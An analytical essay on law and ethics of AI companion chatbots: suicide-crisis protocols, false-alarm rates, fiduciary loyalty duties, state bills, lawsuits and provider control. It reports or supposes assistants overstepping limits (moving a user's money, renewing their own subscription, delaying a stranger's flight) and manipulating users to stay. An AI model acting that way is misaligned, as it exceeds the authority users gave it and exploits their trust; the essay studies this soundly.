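California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol on its website and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made, without identifying anyone, and describe how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts.

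New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier and also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The companion chatbot laws that Washington and Oregon passed in 2026 include similar protocols and are due to take effect in January 2027. These laws also contain rules against manipulation. Their crisis provisions require the company to tell the user where to find help but don't require it to call her family, so they leave her to decide whether to contact anyone.

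Chinese regulators have been more willing to involve other people. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins) reports that five government agencies published interim measures on April 10, 2026, to take effect on July 15. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction.

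The draft that regulators published for comment in December 2025 would have required providers to have a person take over the conversation when a user clearly said she intended to kill or harm herself, and then to contact her guardian or emergency contact. Children and elderly people would have had to supply those details when they registered. Officials may have changed these provisions before adopting the measures. Under a rule like the draft's, the provider would make the call because the law required it, so it wouldn't need the user's permission or a close relationship with her.

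### False alarms when emergencies are rare

An accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 100 of a million users are in immediate danger, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else is right about 99% of users. But it flags 95 people in danger and 9,999 who aren't, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real.

The calculation depends on the share of users in danger (*p*), the share of them the detector catches (*s*), and the share of other users it wrongly flags (*f*). The proportion of alarms that are real is:

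*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Human reviewers help a great deal. Suppose they approve 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones.

| Method | People in danger flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 1%, then human review | 86 | 500 | 15% |

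Reviewers also miss nine or ten people whom the detector had caught. The results improve if emergencies are more common among the users, as they may be among people who choose to name a trusted contact. If 1,000 of the million users were in danger, the 1% detector would do as well without reviewers as the 0.1% detector does in the table.

These figures are invented, and providers have published little about how often their real detectors are wrong. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its systems sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It also said that ChatGPT's safety training could weaken over a long exchange, so a model that first gave a hotline number might later give a dangerous answer. This is worrying for long-term users like Dana. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it hasn't said which figures the reports will contain.

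In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models that predict suicide, mostly from patients' health records. Most of the models looked accurate overall, but for most of them, no more than about 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. A chatbot that reads a user's messages as they arrive might do better, because recognising that someone is in danger tonight is easier than predicting a death months ahead.

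Some responses do so little harm that they are justified even when most alarms are false. A banner with a hotline number is worth showing even if 99 out of 100 people dismiss it, and Anthropic says that it prefers offering help unnecessarily to missing someone who needs it. In the example, there are about six false alarms for each real one after human review. Six awkward calls from a friend seem acceptable if a seventh reaches someone in danger. Six unnecessary police visits would be much harder to justify, because officers can frighten or even injure a person in distress.

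### Whether users will stop confiding

The case for stepping in is that suicidal crises often pass, so a friend who arrives in time may save a life, whereas a person who resents an unwanted call can still complain about it later. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that an estimated million or more people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. Some of them have probably told nobody else.

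But many people tell a chatbot things because they think nobody else will hear. If they learn that it may report them, they could keep quiet. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in danger in the last row of the table stop mentioning suicide. The system now alerts someone about 68 people instead of 86. The 20 who stopped don't get a hotline number either, which they would probably have seen if the provider didn't send alerts. Alerts could still do more good than harm, but only if a call from a friend helps the 68 much more than a hotline number would have.

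Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbot users react like this. The closest evidence concerns therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff* duties, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, it covers only homicide, and the states may have differed in ways it didn't capture, but it suggests that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

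Some people at risk are open to alerts. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that in focus groups, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. An optional alert like this should discourage few people from confiding in the AI, since those who dislike the idea needn't sign up.

The feature may miss the people who most need it. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. Others have never heard of the feature. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing in the setup mentioned it, and when she asked, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Providers could partly fix this by asking every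 new user whether they want to name someone, much as a doctor's receptionist does.

### Dana's emergency call

Suppose Dana named Marcus in March as the person to call if she seemed likely to kill herself, and he agreed. If the assistant calls him in June because she has said she means to kill herself that night, it is doing what she asked. By naming him, she accepted that he would learn something private, and she chose him knowing how he would probably react. The assistant should tell her that it is calling, and should tell Marcus only that she may be in danger and needs him to check on her.

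It would be different if the assistant had chosen the contact, because it can know a great deal about a user and still not know that calling a particular person is dangerous. It might pick Dana's sister because they message each other most, without realising that a quarrel between them caused Dana's despair. For another user, the person who messages most might be a violent husband. A saved emergency contact is better evidence of whom to call, but a user may have listed her mother in case of a car crash and never want her to hear about her despair.

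If Dana has made no choice in advance, the assistant would have to rely on necessity, but it can still ask her. It could say, "I'm worried about you. Can I call Marcus, or would you rather call him yourself?" If she says that she has had such thoughts for years and has no plan to act on them, there may be no emergency. The assistant should then respect a refusal, offer her a hotline and keep talking to her.

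If a user says that she has already hurt herself and then stops replying, the assistant can't ask her anything, and every minute matters. The assistant would then be justified in contacting emergency services, if it can, even though she never agreed to it. They can reach her faster than a friend across town, and they are less likely than a contact chosen by software to have contributed to the crisis. The justification comes from the danger, so a stranger who had met her online ten minutes earlier would be justified in doing the same. The assistant's long acquaintance with her might help it recognise the danger or give the ambulance her address.

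The hardest case is when Dana has a plan for tonight, is still typing, and says no. Lord Goff's condition that a person must be able to form the wish rationally gives some room to override her, because an acute crisis can distort judgement. But a program that reads only her messages is poorly placed to judge this, so a trained person should review the case if there is time. Her own earlier instructions would help more. She could have written in March, "Call Marcus even if I tell you not to", much as some psychiatric patients write advance directives about their treatment. OpenAI's rule that a user can remove her contact at any time protects someone who has changed her mind, but it also lets her withdraw the permission during a crisis.

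Even when the assistant is justified in calling for help without Dana's agreement, it may do very little else without it. Once Marcus or paramedics are with her, someone more suitable has taken over. The assistant would still have to ask Dana before telling her employer that she won't be in on Monday.

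## Whether providers owe their users loyalty

Even if Dana's trust doesn't give her assistant authority to act for her, it may place duties on the company that provides the assistant. That company controls how the assistant behaves, and she can't see how it makes decisions. For about 25 years, legal scholars have debated whether companies in this position should owe their users the kind of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients.

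### Information fiduciaries

Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online companies and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Daniel Solove, who proposed something similar in 2004 without knowing of Kerr's article, recounts this history in a post for TeachPrivacy, his training company. Balkin (2015) later made the idea influential with *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*.

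Balkin defines an information fiduciary as someone whose relationship with another person creates special duties regarding the information they obtain through it. Doctors and lawyers are the traditional examples. They encourage their clients to confide in them, and those clients can't easily check their work. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position, because they keep their operations secret while inviting users to trust them. He accepts that a company may owe its users less than a doctor owes patients, depending on its business and the kind of trust it encourages.

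Balkin also aimed to show that privacy rules enforcing a fiduciary's duties wouldn't violate the First Amendment, which limits how far American governments can restrict what companies do with information. He also thinks users should keep some constitutional protection against government searches of what they have told a company with these duties.

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea of information fiduciaries, but Congress didn't pass it. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* pointed out that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argued that the idea was more useful as a model for privacy statutes.

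### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critics are Khan and Pozen (2019). In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they use Facebook as their main example and argue that its directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers are the only customers who pay Facebook, so it has little reason to put users first.

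Khan and Pozen also think a doctor is a poor analogy for Facebook. A doctor exercises expert judgement about one patient and needs to know her secrets to treat her. Facebook gives people access to a network, which it could do without tracking them. Patients also broadly understand what they have agreed to, but surveys they cite in *Symposium* suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests.

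Khan and Pozen worry most that a fiduciary law would replace stronger ones. In 2016, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could choose to become information fiduciaries and, in return, federal law would override many state and local privacy rules. In an interview with Fitch, Pozen called this a raw deal for the public. He preferred limits on market dominance, taxes on data collection, or bans on certain ways of making money. He also saw Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the fiduciary idea as a bad sign.

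Lange notes that critics also doubt anyone could enforce such duties at the scale of a large platform. A judge can examine how one accountant treated one client, but Facebook has billions of users. Cohen argues in *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions* that conventional regulation faces the same difficulty as fiduciary duties, because both have to govern automated processes that run continuously and at scale.

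In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replies that the conflict with shareholders is an illusion. Directors of a Delaware company must pursue profit within the law, and they can be personally liable if they deliberately make the company break it. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, directors would have to comply even if it cost shareholders money. Tuch adds that financial firms with shareholders already owe duties to their clients, and that courts haven't found the problem Khan and Pozen describe in that industry. In his view, a company's strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties on it.

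Tuch seems right about the law, but part of the objection still holds. Pozen argued that directors will favour shareholders wherever the law leaves them a choice, and a vague duty leaves them many choices. A board required to "act in users' best interests" could still decide for itself whether to make its assistant slightly less affectionate. A specific rule, such as a ban on selling subscriptions to someone who has just started talking about a death in the family, would leave directors less choice.

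### Lange's argument from design

Lange applies fiduciary theory to AI assistants that people use over a long period. He thinks AI developers can become fiduciaries on the facts of the relationship, without holding a recognised role such as trustee. Developers have wide control over things that matter to users, users can't protect themselves against misuse of that control, and they rely on developers more over time.

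Those features aren't enough by themselves, since employers also have a lot of control over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks the developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and that it does this through the companion's design. A companion that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user's welfare presents itself as acting for her and invites her to rely on it. He argues that such an undertaking can bind a developer even if its terms of service deny it.

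This is the most disputable step. The Canadian and British courts that rejected trust as a basis for fiduciary duties also looked for an undertaking, and the *Hopcraft* judges didn't find one in a car dealer's promise to recommend the best deal. A provider could say its assistant is friendly in the way a good salesman is. Lange's best answer is that a salesman's customer knows he wants to sell her a car, whereas Dana's assistant has behaved for eight months as though it wanted nothing from her. An American court might accept that, but an English one would probably want something closer to a commitment.

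Lange names three signs of a stronger undertaking: what the developer built the system for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long it expects them to keep using it. A companion therefore requires more care and candour than a productivity tool. But the developer owes all four duties for any system that passes the threshold, and he thinks a general-purpose assistant can pass it if someone has used it for months and given it a lot of personal context.

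| Duty | What the developer owes | Measures Lange derives |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting its interest in engagement ahead of users' interests | Separate engagement teams from those who design what affects users; independent review of training and testing; records of why it made each decision; identifiable people in charge |
| Care | Finding and responding to harms that users can't see | Monitoring across many users; thresholds that catch slow decline as well as crises; written plans for intervening; reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer |
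| Candour | Telling users what they need to know to protect themselves | A system that expresses only commitments the developer can keep; notice of important changes, with reasons; access to past conversations; time to leave |
| Good faith | Using its control for purposes that fit the relationship | Internal review of important changes; stronger reasons for changes made for users' own good, with a choice of settings where possible; a say for users; records of the reasons |

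### Removing the conflict of interest

The duty of loyalty is the most demanding of the four. A developer that profits when users keep talking, and controls what keeps them talking, has a conflict of interest whenever more talking is bad for them. Lange says the developer breaches its duty if its interest in profit shapes its decisions, even if no one is harmed. He compares it to a trustee who invests trust money in her own business. She has done wrong even if the business succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision not influenced by her private interest.

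His rule for such conflicts comes from fiduciary law. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the developer's judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

The loyalty measures in the table all aim to neutralise the conflict. Lange admits this is harder for chatbots than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from his advice, so a firm can change how it pays him and keep the advice. A chatbot's developer may train the model on the same signals that measure engagement, so the conflict can end up in the advice itself. By Lange's rule, a developer that can't separate the conflict from the advice must stop, however popular the product is.

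Whether relying on user feedback is disloyal depends on what the developer measures. Lange sees no conflict in feedback that shows whether users benefited. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, so relying on them is mainly a problem of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't correct for it because that would reduce engagement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, so providers who have read this finding know at least one way in which a positive rating can mislead.

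Care includes a duty to find out whether the system is harming users. A user who reads her conversations one at a time may not notice that she has become more isolated over several months, but the developer could see such patterns across many users. Lange thinks a developer breaches this duty if it could reasonably look for harm and doesn't, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. He allows developers to protect privacy by limiting what they can see, but not to use privacy as an excuse for staying ignorant. He acknowledges that a company that watches its users more closely also gains more power over them.

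The system has to be candid during the conversation as well as in a warning when someone signs up. Lange points out that people warned that a chatbot tends to flatter them will forget the warning, or assume that a particular compliment is sincere.

### Duties that arise from what the system says

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) also argues that some AI companies owe their users fiduciary duties, but puts more weight on how companies market their systems and how the systems present themselves. Marks argues that Balkin and Zittrain's proposal failed because social media and search platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Companies now advertise AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and those systems encourage all three.

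Marks wants courts to look at a system's marketing and design, what it tells users about itself, and how they rely on it. He argues that a system can create the duty through its own speech, but that the company that deployed it is responsible. If Dana's assistant told her every night that it would always put her first, she could use those words against the company even if nobody there had written them.

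Some users, however, treat a chatbot as an authority although it has never claimed to be one. Marks describes a spectrum from systems that companies sell as substitutes for professionals to systems whose users project authority onto them, and he thinks a company's duties depend on where its system falls. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who called Claude their master would probably fall near the projection end, and someone who coaxed a chatbot into a promise during role-play might too. Marks's view gives companies some protection, though it could be hard to tell whether a user invented the authority or the system gradually encouraged her to believe in it.

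Marks proposes duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Care would require competence at whatever the company built the system to do. The company would take on only those duties of a doctor or lawyer that match the function its system had undertaken, but it couldn't escape them through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts can begin imposing these duties without new legislation, because they already identify fiduciary relationships from the facts of a case. That is more plausible in the United States, where judges found that Burdett's accountant was a fiduciary, than in Britain after *Hopcraft*.

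The idea that an assistant should be loyal to its user is older than today's chatbots. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, proposed that developers of assistants such as Siri and Alexa should remove clear conflicts of interest and plainly disclose any that remained. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, similarly proposes that companies design conversational agents as "digital fiduciaries".

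Erickson gives examples of how a loyal agent might behave. If someone asks about small-business loans and the provider has taken money from payday lenders, the agent should disclose this at the top of its answer. If someone asks Grok about Elon Musk, it could remind them who owns it. If the conflict of interest is serious enough, the agent might decline to answer. It would also keep users' information private except in extraordinary circumstances, and gently challenge users when they seem to be making a mistake.

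Disclosure is the weakest part of Erickson's proposal. Aguirre and colleagues worry that people will ignore disclosure notices once they are everywhere, as they do with cookie banners. Wilkinson-Ryan's research suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make clients less willing to question advice. Erickson also suggests eliminating conflicts or refusing to answer, which is closer to Lange's rule.

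Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't be loyal by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies behind the agent. His proposal therefore doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can care about anyone.

### Whether the newer accounts answer Khan and Pozen

There is a fairly good answer to the objection that AI providers are unlike doctors. A chatbot that advises someone about her marriage tailors its answer to her, as a doctor would, and needs private information to do so. Many users also pay for their assistants, so advertisers aren't the only customers. But a subscription doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company that charges $20 a month still gains when a lonely customer can't bring herself to cancel, and it may gain more from her than from someone who got what she needed and left.

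The newer proposals are also narrower. Lange applies his duties only to extended use of an assistant that a developer hosts, and Marks applies his to what a particular system undertook to do, so neither would make every website a fiduciary. But Lange's threshold includes people who have used an ordinary assistant for months, so his duties could still cover an enormous number of users.

Scale therefore remains a problem. Marks relies on courts to examine the facts of each relationship, which is slow and expensive when the user has lost $20. Lange's measures could protect millions of people at once because they change how a company works, but he offers them for companies to adopt and says his account isn't itself a regulatory approach. A company could create a review board and ignore it. Lange recognises this danger and wants outside reviewers who can inspect training data and publish what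 they find. Someone would still have to give them that power, probably by statute.

Lange says the duties he proposes should complement stronger regulation, and neither account requires Balkin and Zittrain's bargain. Pozen accepted in 2019 that the two approaches could coexist in theory but doubted that they would in practice, because part of the fiduciary idea's appeal was that it left companies' business models alone. Lange's version is much less appealing to companies, because it could require them to give up a profitable way of training their models.

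### Whether the word "fiduciary" would invite too much trust

A provider might also welcome the label because users would probably confide more in an assistant if they were told it was legally bound to be loyal. Aguirre and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because an assistant that knows more can do more for its user. But the label would also be useful to a careless or dishonest provider. Lange's measures mostly operate inside the company, so Dana couldn't easily tell whether her provider was following them.

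An official-sounding title could win trust that a system hasn't earned, much as flattery did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. It could also make users less careful about problems a loyalty duty doesn't cover, such as honest mistakes, which even a completely loyal doctor can make when reading a scan.

On the other hand, people like Dana confide in chatbots without any such label. Extra legal protection would probably help them more than a little extra trust would hurt them. The law could also impose the duty without letting companies use it in their advertising. Users need to know that they can complain, but a notice could say "You can sue us if we exploit your trust" instead of "You can trust us". An experiment could test how each message affects what people are willing to disclose.

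### The duty of loyalty in North Carolina's bill

North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, which Senator Burgin filed in March 2025, would turn the academic idea of loyalty into law. *AI Chatbots* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2025) would forbid companies to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. Its wording closely follows a definition of loyalty by the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The bill would cover companies with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users, with exceptions for government bodies and some non-commercial services.

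Several narrower duties follow from the general one. A company may not design its chatbot to influence people towards results against their best interests. It must also personalise content loyally, collect no more information than it needs, and protect that information from third parties. If it offers companionship or emotional support, it must have reasonably effective systems to "detect and prevent emotional dependence", and must put the user's psychological well-being ahead of keeping her as a customer.

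This last duty could go too far. A widower who talks to an AI companion every evening might depend on it emotionally and be better off for it, and the bill doesn't explain how a company should tell his case from a harmful one. The duty would also be difficult to comply with. The bill requires companies to remove identifying details from conversations before storing or analysing them and, in fields such as mental health support, to delete messages automatically after 30 days. A company that obeyed those rules might struggle to notice a dependence that had developed over eight months.

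Enforcement is the bill's strongest feature. The attorney general or any user who had suffered an injury could sue. The user could recover her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees, and the company couldn't make her waive this right. If Dana's provider had used her grief to sell her a $20 renewal, she would have little reason to sue for $20, but she might sue for $1,000 plus legal fees. If it had treated 100,000 customers the same way, it could owe $100 million, which partly answers the objection about scale.

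The bill has not become law. It was still in committee in March 2026, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). In May, Burgin introduced another bill on the same subject, North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026). Another senator tried to add a duty of loyalty for chatbots to a different bill with North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), but the Senate tabled (set aside) the amendment.

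### Product liability instead of loyalty

Three advocacy groups took a different approach in their January 2026 model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which starts from the view that "Chatbots are products, not people." A provider would have a duty to ensure that its chatbot doesn't cause injury, and would be liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care, much as a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty airbag.

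That helps someone who has been injured, because she doesn't have to prove a special relationship or show that anyone was careless. It helps less when a chatbot has served its maker's interests without injuring the user, which Lange would call a breach of loyalty.

The model bill has specific rules for some of those cases. Providers couldn't sell users' conversations or use them to target advertisements, and they would need an adult's consent to train on them. They could profile a user's personality only as far as necessary to fulfill her request. They also couldn't suggest that a chatbot's answers were equivalent to those of a doctor, a lawyer or a certified financial fiduciary, or that conversations with it were confidential. The bill is thus meant to prevent some misplaced trust, whereas fiduciary proposals are meant to make companies act as users trust them to.

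The bill might still not cover the late-night sales pitch Dana received, because it defines an advertisement as something a provider displays in exchange for payment or another benefit from the brand, and no one else pays a company to promote its own subscription. But the bill's limits on profiling could apply if the assistant had classified her as someone who buys things when she is upset.

### What legislatures have enacted

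Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law contains no general duty of loyalty. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

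It also has a detailed list of manipulative techniques. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- prompting users to come back for emotional support, or discouraging breaks;
- praising them excessively to build attachment;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- acting lonely, hurt or abandoned when they want to leave, cut down or delete their account;
- encouraging them to isolate themselves from family and friends, or to keep things from their parents;
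- asking for gifts or purchases as a way to maintain the relationship.

These rules would cover many of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, such as those in which a companion implied it would suffer. They may not cover the most effective tactic, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, unless a court treated the hint as discouraging a break.

However, the rules on manipulation apply only when the company knows that a user is under 18 or has aimed the chatbot at minors. Dana is an adult, so her assistant could plead with her to stay, or tell her that a lifetime plan would keep them together, without breaking this part of the law. If the assistant deceived her, she might still have a claim under ordinary consumer protection law. Legislators may have been wary of telling adults what sort of companion they can have. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes chatbot bills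 as attempts to "regulate loneliness", and such regulation is easier to justify for children than for adults.

A breach of Washington's law counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, and users can sue. LexBlog notes that they can't claim a fixed sum without proving a loss, as they can under Oregon's law. California's earlier companion law lacks the other two states' broader bans on manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

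Specific rules like these avoid the vagueness that Pozen's argument relies on. It is much easier for a company to check whether its chatbot acts hurt when a teenager says goodbye than to work out what loyalty requires. But a list covers only the techniques legislators have thought of, and a company can train its model to find others. A general duty of loyalty would be most useful as an addition to such a list, to cover tactics nobody had foreseen.

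### What the lawsuits plead

Most families who have sued over chatbot harm have treated the chatbot as a dangerous product. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app could count as a product where the alleged harm came from its design rather than from the ideas its chatbots expressed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

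The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, along with unfair business practices and wrongful death, and brought a claim on behalf of his estate. In November 2025, lawyers announced seven more suits against OpenAI, with claims including assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter, product liability, negligence and consumer protection violations.

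Neither Garcia's complaint nor the Raines' includes a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and the lawyers' announcement of the seven later suits listed no such claim. People have filed more suits since, and one may include it. The facts would sometimes fit Marks's theory. Garcia alleged, for example, that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a licensed psychotherapist.

Product liability claims make sense for these families. To win, they have to show that a defect caused the death, but not that the company had become their child's fiduciary, which no established precedent supports. A fiduciary claim would be more useful to someone with a smaller, purely financial loss, because American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for financial loss alone. If Dana regretted buying a $3,000 lifetime plan, she would have to rely on consumer protection law, undue influence or a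 duty of loyalty.

### What a duty of loyalty would give Dana

If her provider owed her loyalty, she would have a second ground for suing to reclaim the money it took when the assistant renewed its own subscription. She could also sue if the provider had trained the assistant to cancel family visits because lonely customers talk to it more, which would be a flagrant breach.

The provider earned nothing from the debt payment, however, and the payment may have been good for her, so it might not have been disloyal. The assistant still moved her money without permission. Lange similarly argues that a developer who changes a system for users' own good can exceed the authority that the relationship gives it, even if the developer is right about what is good for them.

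A duty to serve Dana's best interests restricts how a provider uses the powers she has given it and doesn't give it new ones. A lawyer must also serve his client's interests, but he still can't settle her case without asking her. A provider might nevertheless argue that if the law requires it to serve Dana's best interests, its assistant may act on them. The North Carolina bill might encourage this argument, since a company with a duty to prevent emotional dependence could decide to message Dana's friends or lock her out for a week.

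Loyalty to a user could make an assistant more dangerous to other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged to dine with a visiting dignitary on his own wedding anniversary. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the dignitary's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's regard for others, which the man presumably has. Requiring the assistant to ask Dana before sending anything would be safer for her sister, who may already have packed.

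## Who controls a system that users trust

A duty of loyalty would fall on whichever company provides Dana's assistant, but she may not know which company that is, and the provider can change. She chose an app with a name and a friendly manner, but one firm may have trained the model while another runs the app. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that advertisers, platforms and toolmakers can also shape what an AI agent does through contract terms, default settings and commercial incentives.

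Baier describes trusting someone as giving them discretion over something one cares about. Dana gives Marcus that discretion when she trusts him, but when she trusts her AI assistant, much of it goes to people she has never heard of. They can change how the assistant behaves toward her or sell the business that runs it.

### Revising a relationship from outside

Philosophers often ask whether an AI has the right qualities to be a friend. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that they should first ask who controls the relationship. He thinks the norms of friendship presuppose three conditions:

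- Independence: what each person contributes comes from that person, not from an outsider's specifications.
- Non-control: no outsider can decide or alter at will how either of them behaves towards the other.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship carries on.

Marcus and Dana's friendship meets all three conditions. Marcus's upbringing shaped him and his boss sets his hours, but nobody can rewrite his temperament or put another man in his place and call it the same friendship. Lange argues that companion chatbots meet none of the conditions. The provider specifies the companion's tone and limits, and the model generates its replies within them. The provider can change those limits at any time, and it can replace the model overnight while keeping the same name and chat history.

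Lange compares this with hiring a nanny. Parents can set her duties and dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find someone else. A provider can change its assistant's temperament. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power", because the provider changes the relationship from outside it, where the user can't hold anyone to account. Dana could ask Marcus why he had turned cold, but if her assistant's replies turned cold after an update, she would be asking an assistant that didn't make the change.

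In February 2023, Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app, Replika. Users who had talked to the same companion for months or years described it as "cold", "distant" and "a different person". Some tried to rebuild the trust by talking to the companion, but Luka could have changed it again at any time.

Lange doesn't think that undoing an update repairs the relationship either. When OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought the old one back, according to Santa Clara University. Some had grieved for what they considered their "only friend". OpenAI could still decide to remove the model again.

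### What is wrong with inviting friendship on these terms

Lange objects to companies that hold this power while designing a product to make users expect commitment, discretion and a chance to make up after a quarrel. He considers this wrong unless weightier reasons justify it. He doesn't object to the power alone, since the maker of a calculator app has it too.

First, as in his account of fiduciary duties, a company that deliberately encourages reliance takes on obligations, even if it never formally promised anything.

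Second, meeting those obligations isn't enough. Suppose a financial advice firm gives fair notice of changes and compensates clients properly, but keeps encouraging them to count on a personal bond with an adviser it may reassign next week. Lange thinks the firm still wrongs them, because it invites expectations that its structure can't support.

Lange argues that users can have such expectations even though they know they are talking to software, because companies design companions precisely so that this knowledge doesn't govern how people engage with them. His example is the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, complaining to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano, who chose the words.

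But Dana can write to the provider, just as Roxane could shout at Cyrano. Lange would say she'd be complaining as a customer, not as a friend. That's true, but a customer with a legal right to a refund may be better off than a friend who gets an apology.

Users also benefit from the provider's power. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lange notes that if a companion ran on the user's own computer, under the user's full control, no outsider could revise it. But the user could then rewrite it whenever it disagreed with them, which doesn't seem much like friendship either. It seems better to limit the provider's power than to abolish it, and Lange's own proposals, such as advance notice and an opt-out period, would limit it.

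His argument also matters for permissions. Dana might let her assistant answer her messages in March, and by June a different model could be answering them. A human agent normally can't pass on his authority without the principal's consent, so Marcus couldn't hand the job of selling Dana's car to his cousin. The law treats both models as Dana's tools, so this rule doesn't strictly apply to them, but the reason for it does, because she judged the old model fit for the task and has had no chance to judge the new one.

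### The Character.AI bankruptcy

A whole company can also change hands. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits and investigations over harm to children. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told creditors and bidders that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. This offer left the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts for another buyer.

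State attorneys general say Character.AI holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile, and the company had given risk scores to users it flagged, according to the California attorney general's description as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. One "therapist" told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to a state filing quoted in Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

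In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. The judge indicated that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures, and he approved the procedures on November 4. The next day the company filed a 48-page standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract included none of the nine conditions. It offered the assets "as is", so any privacy protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

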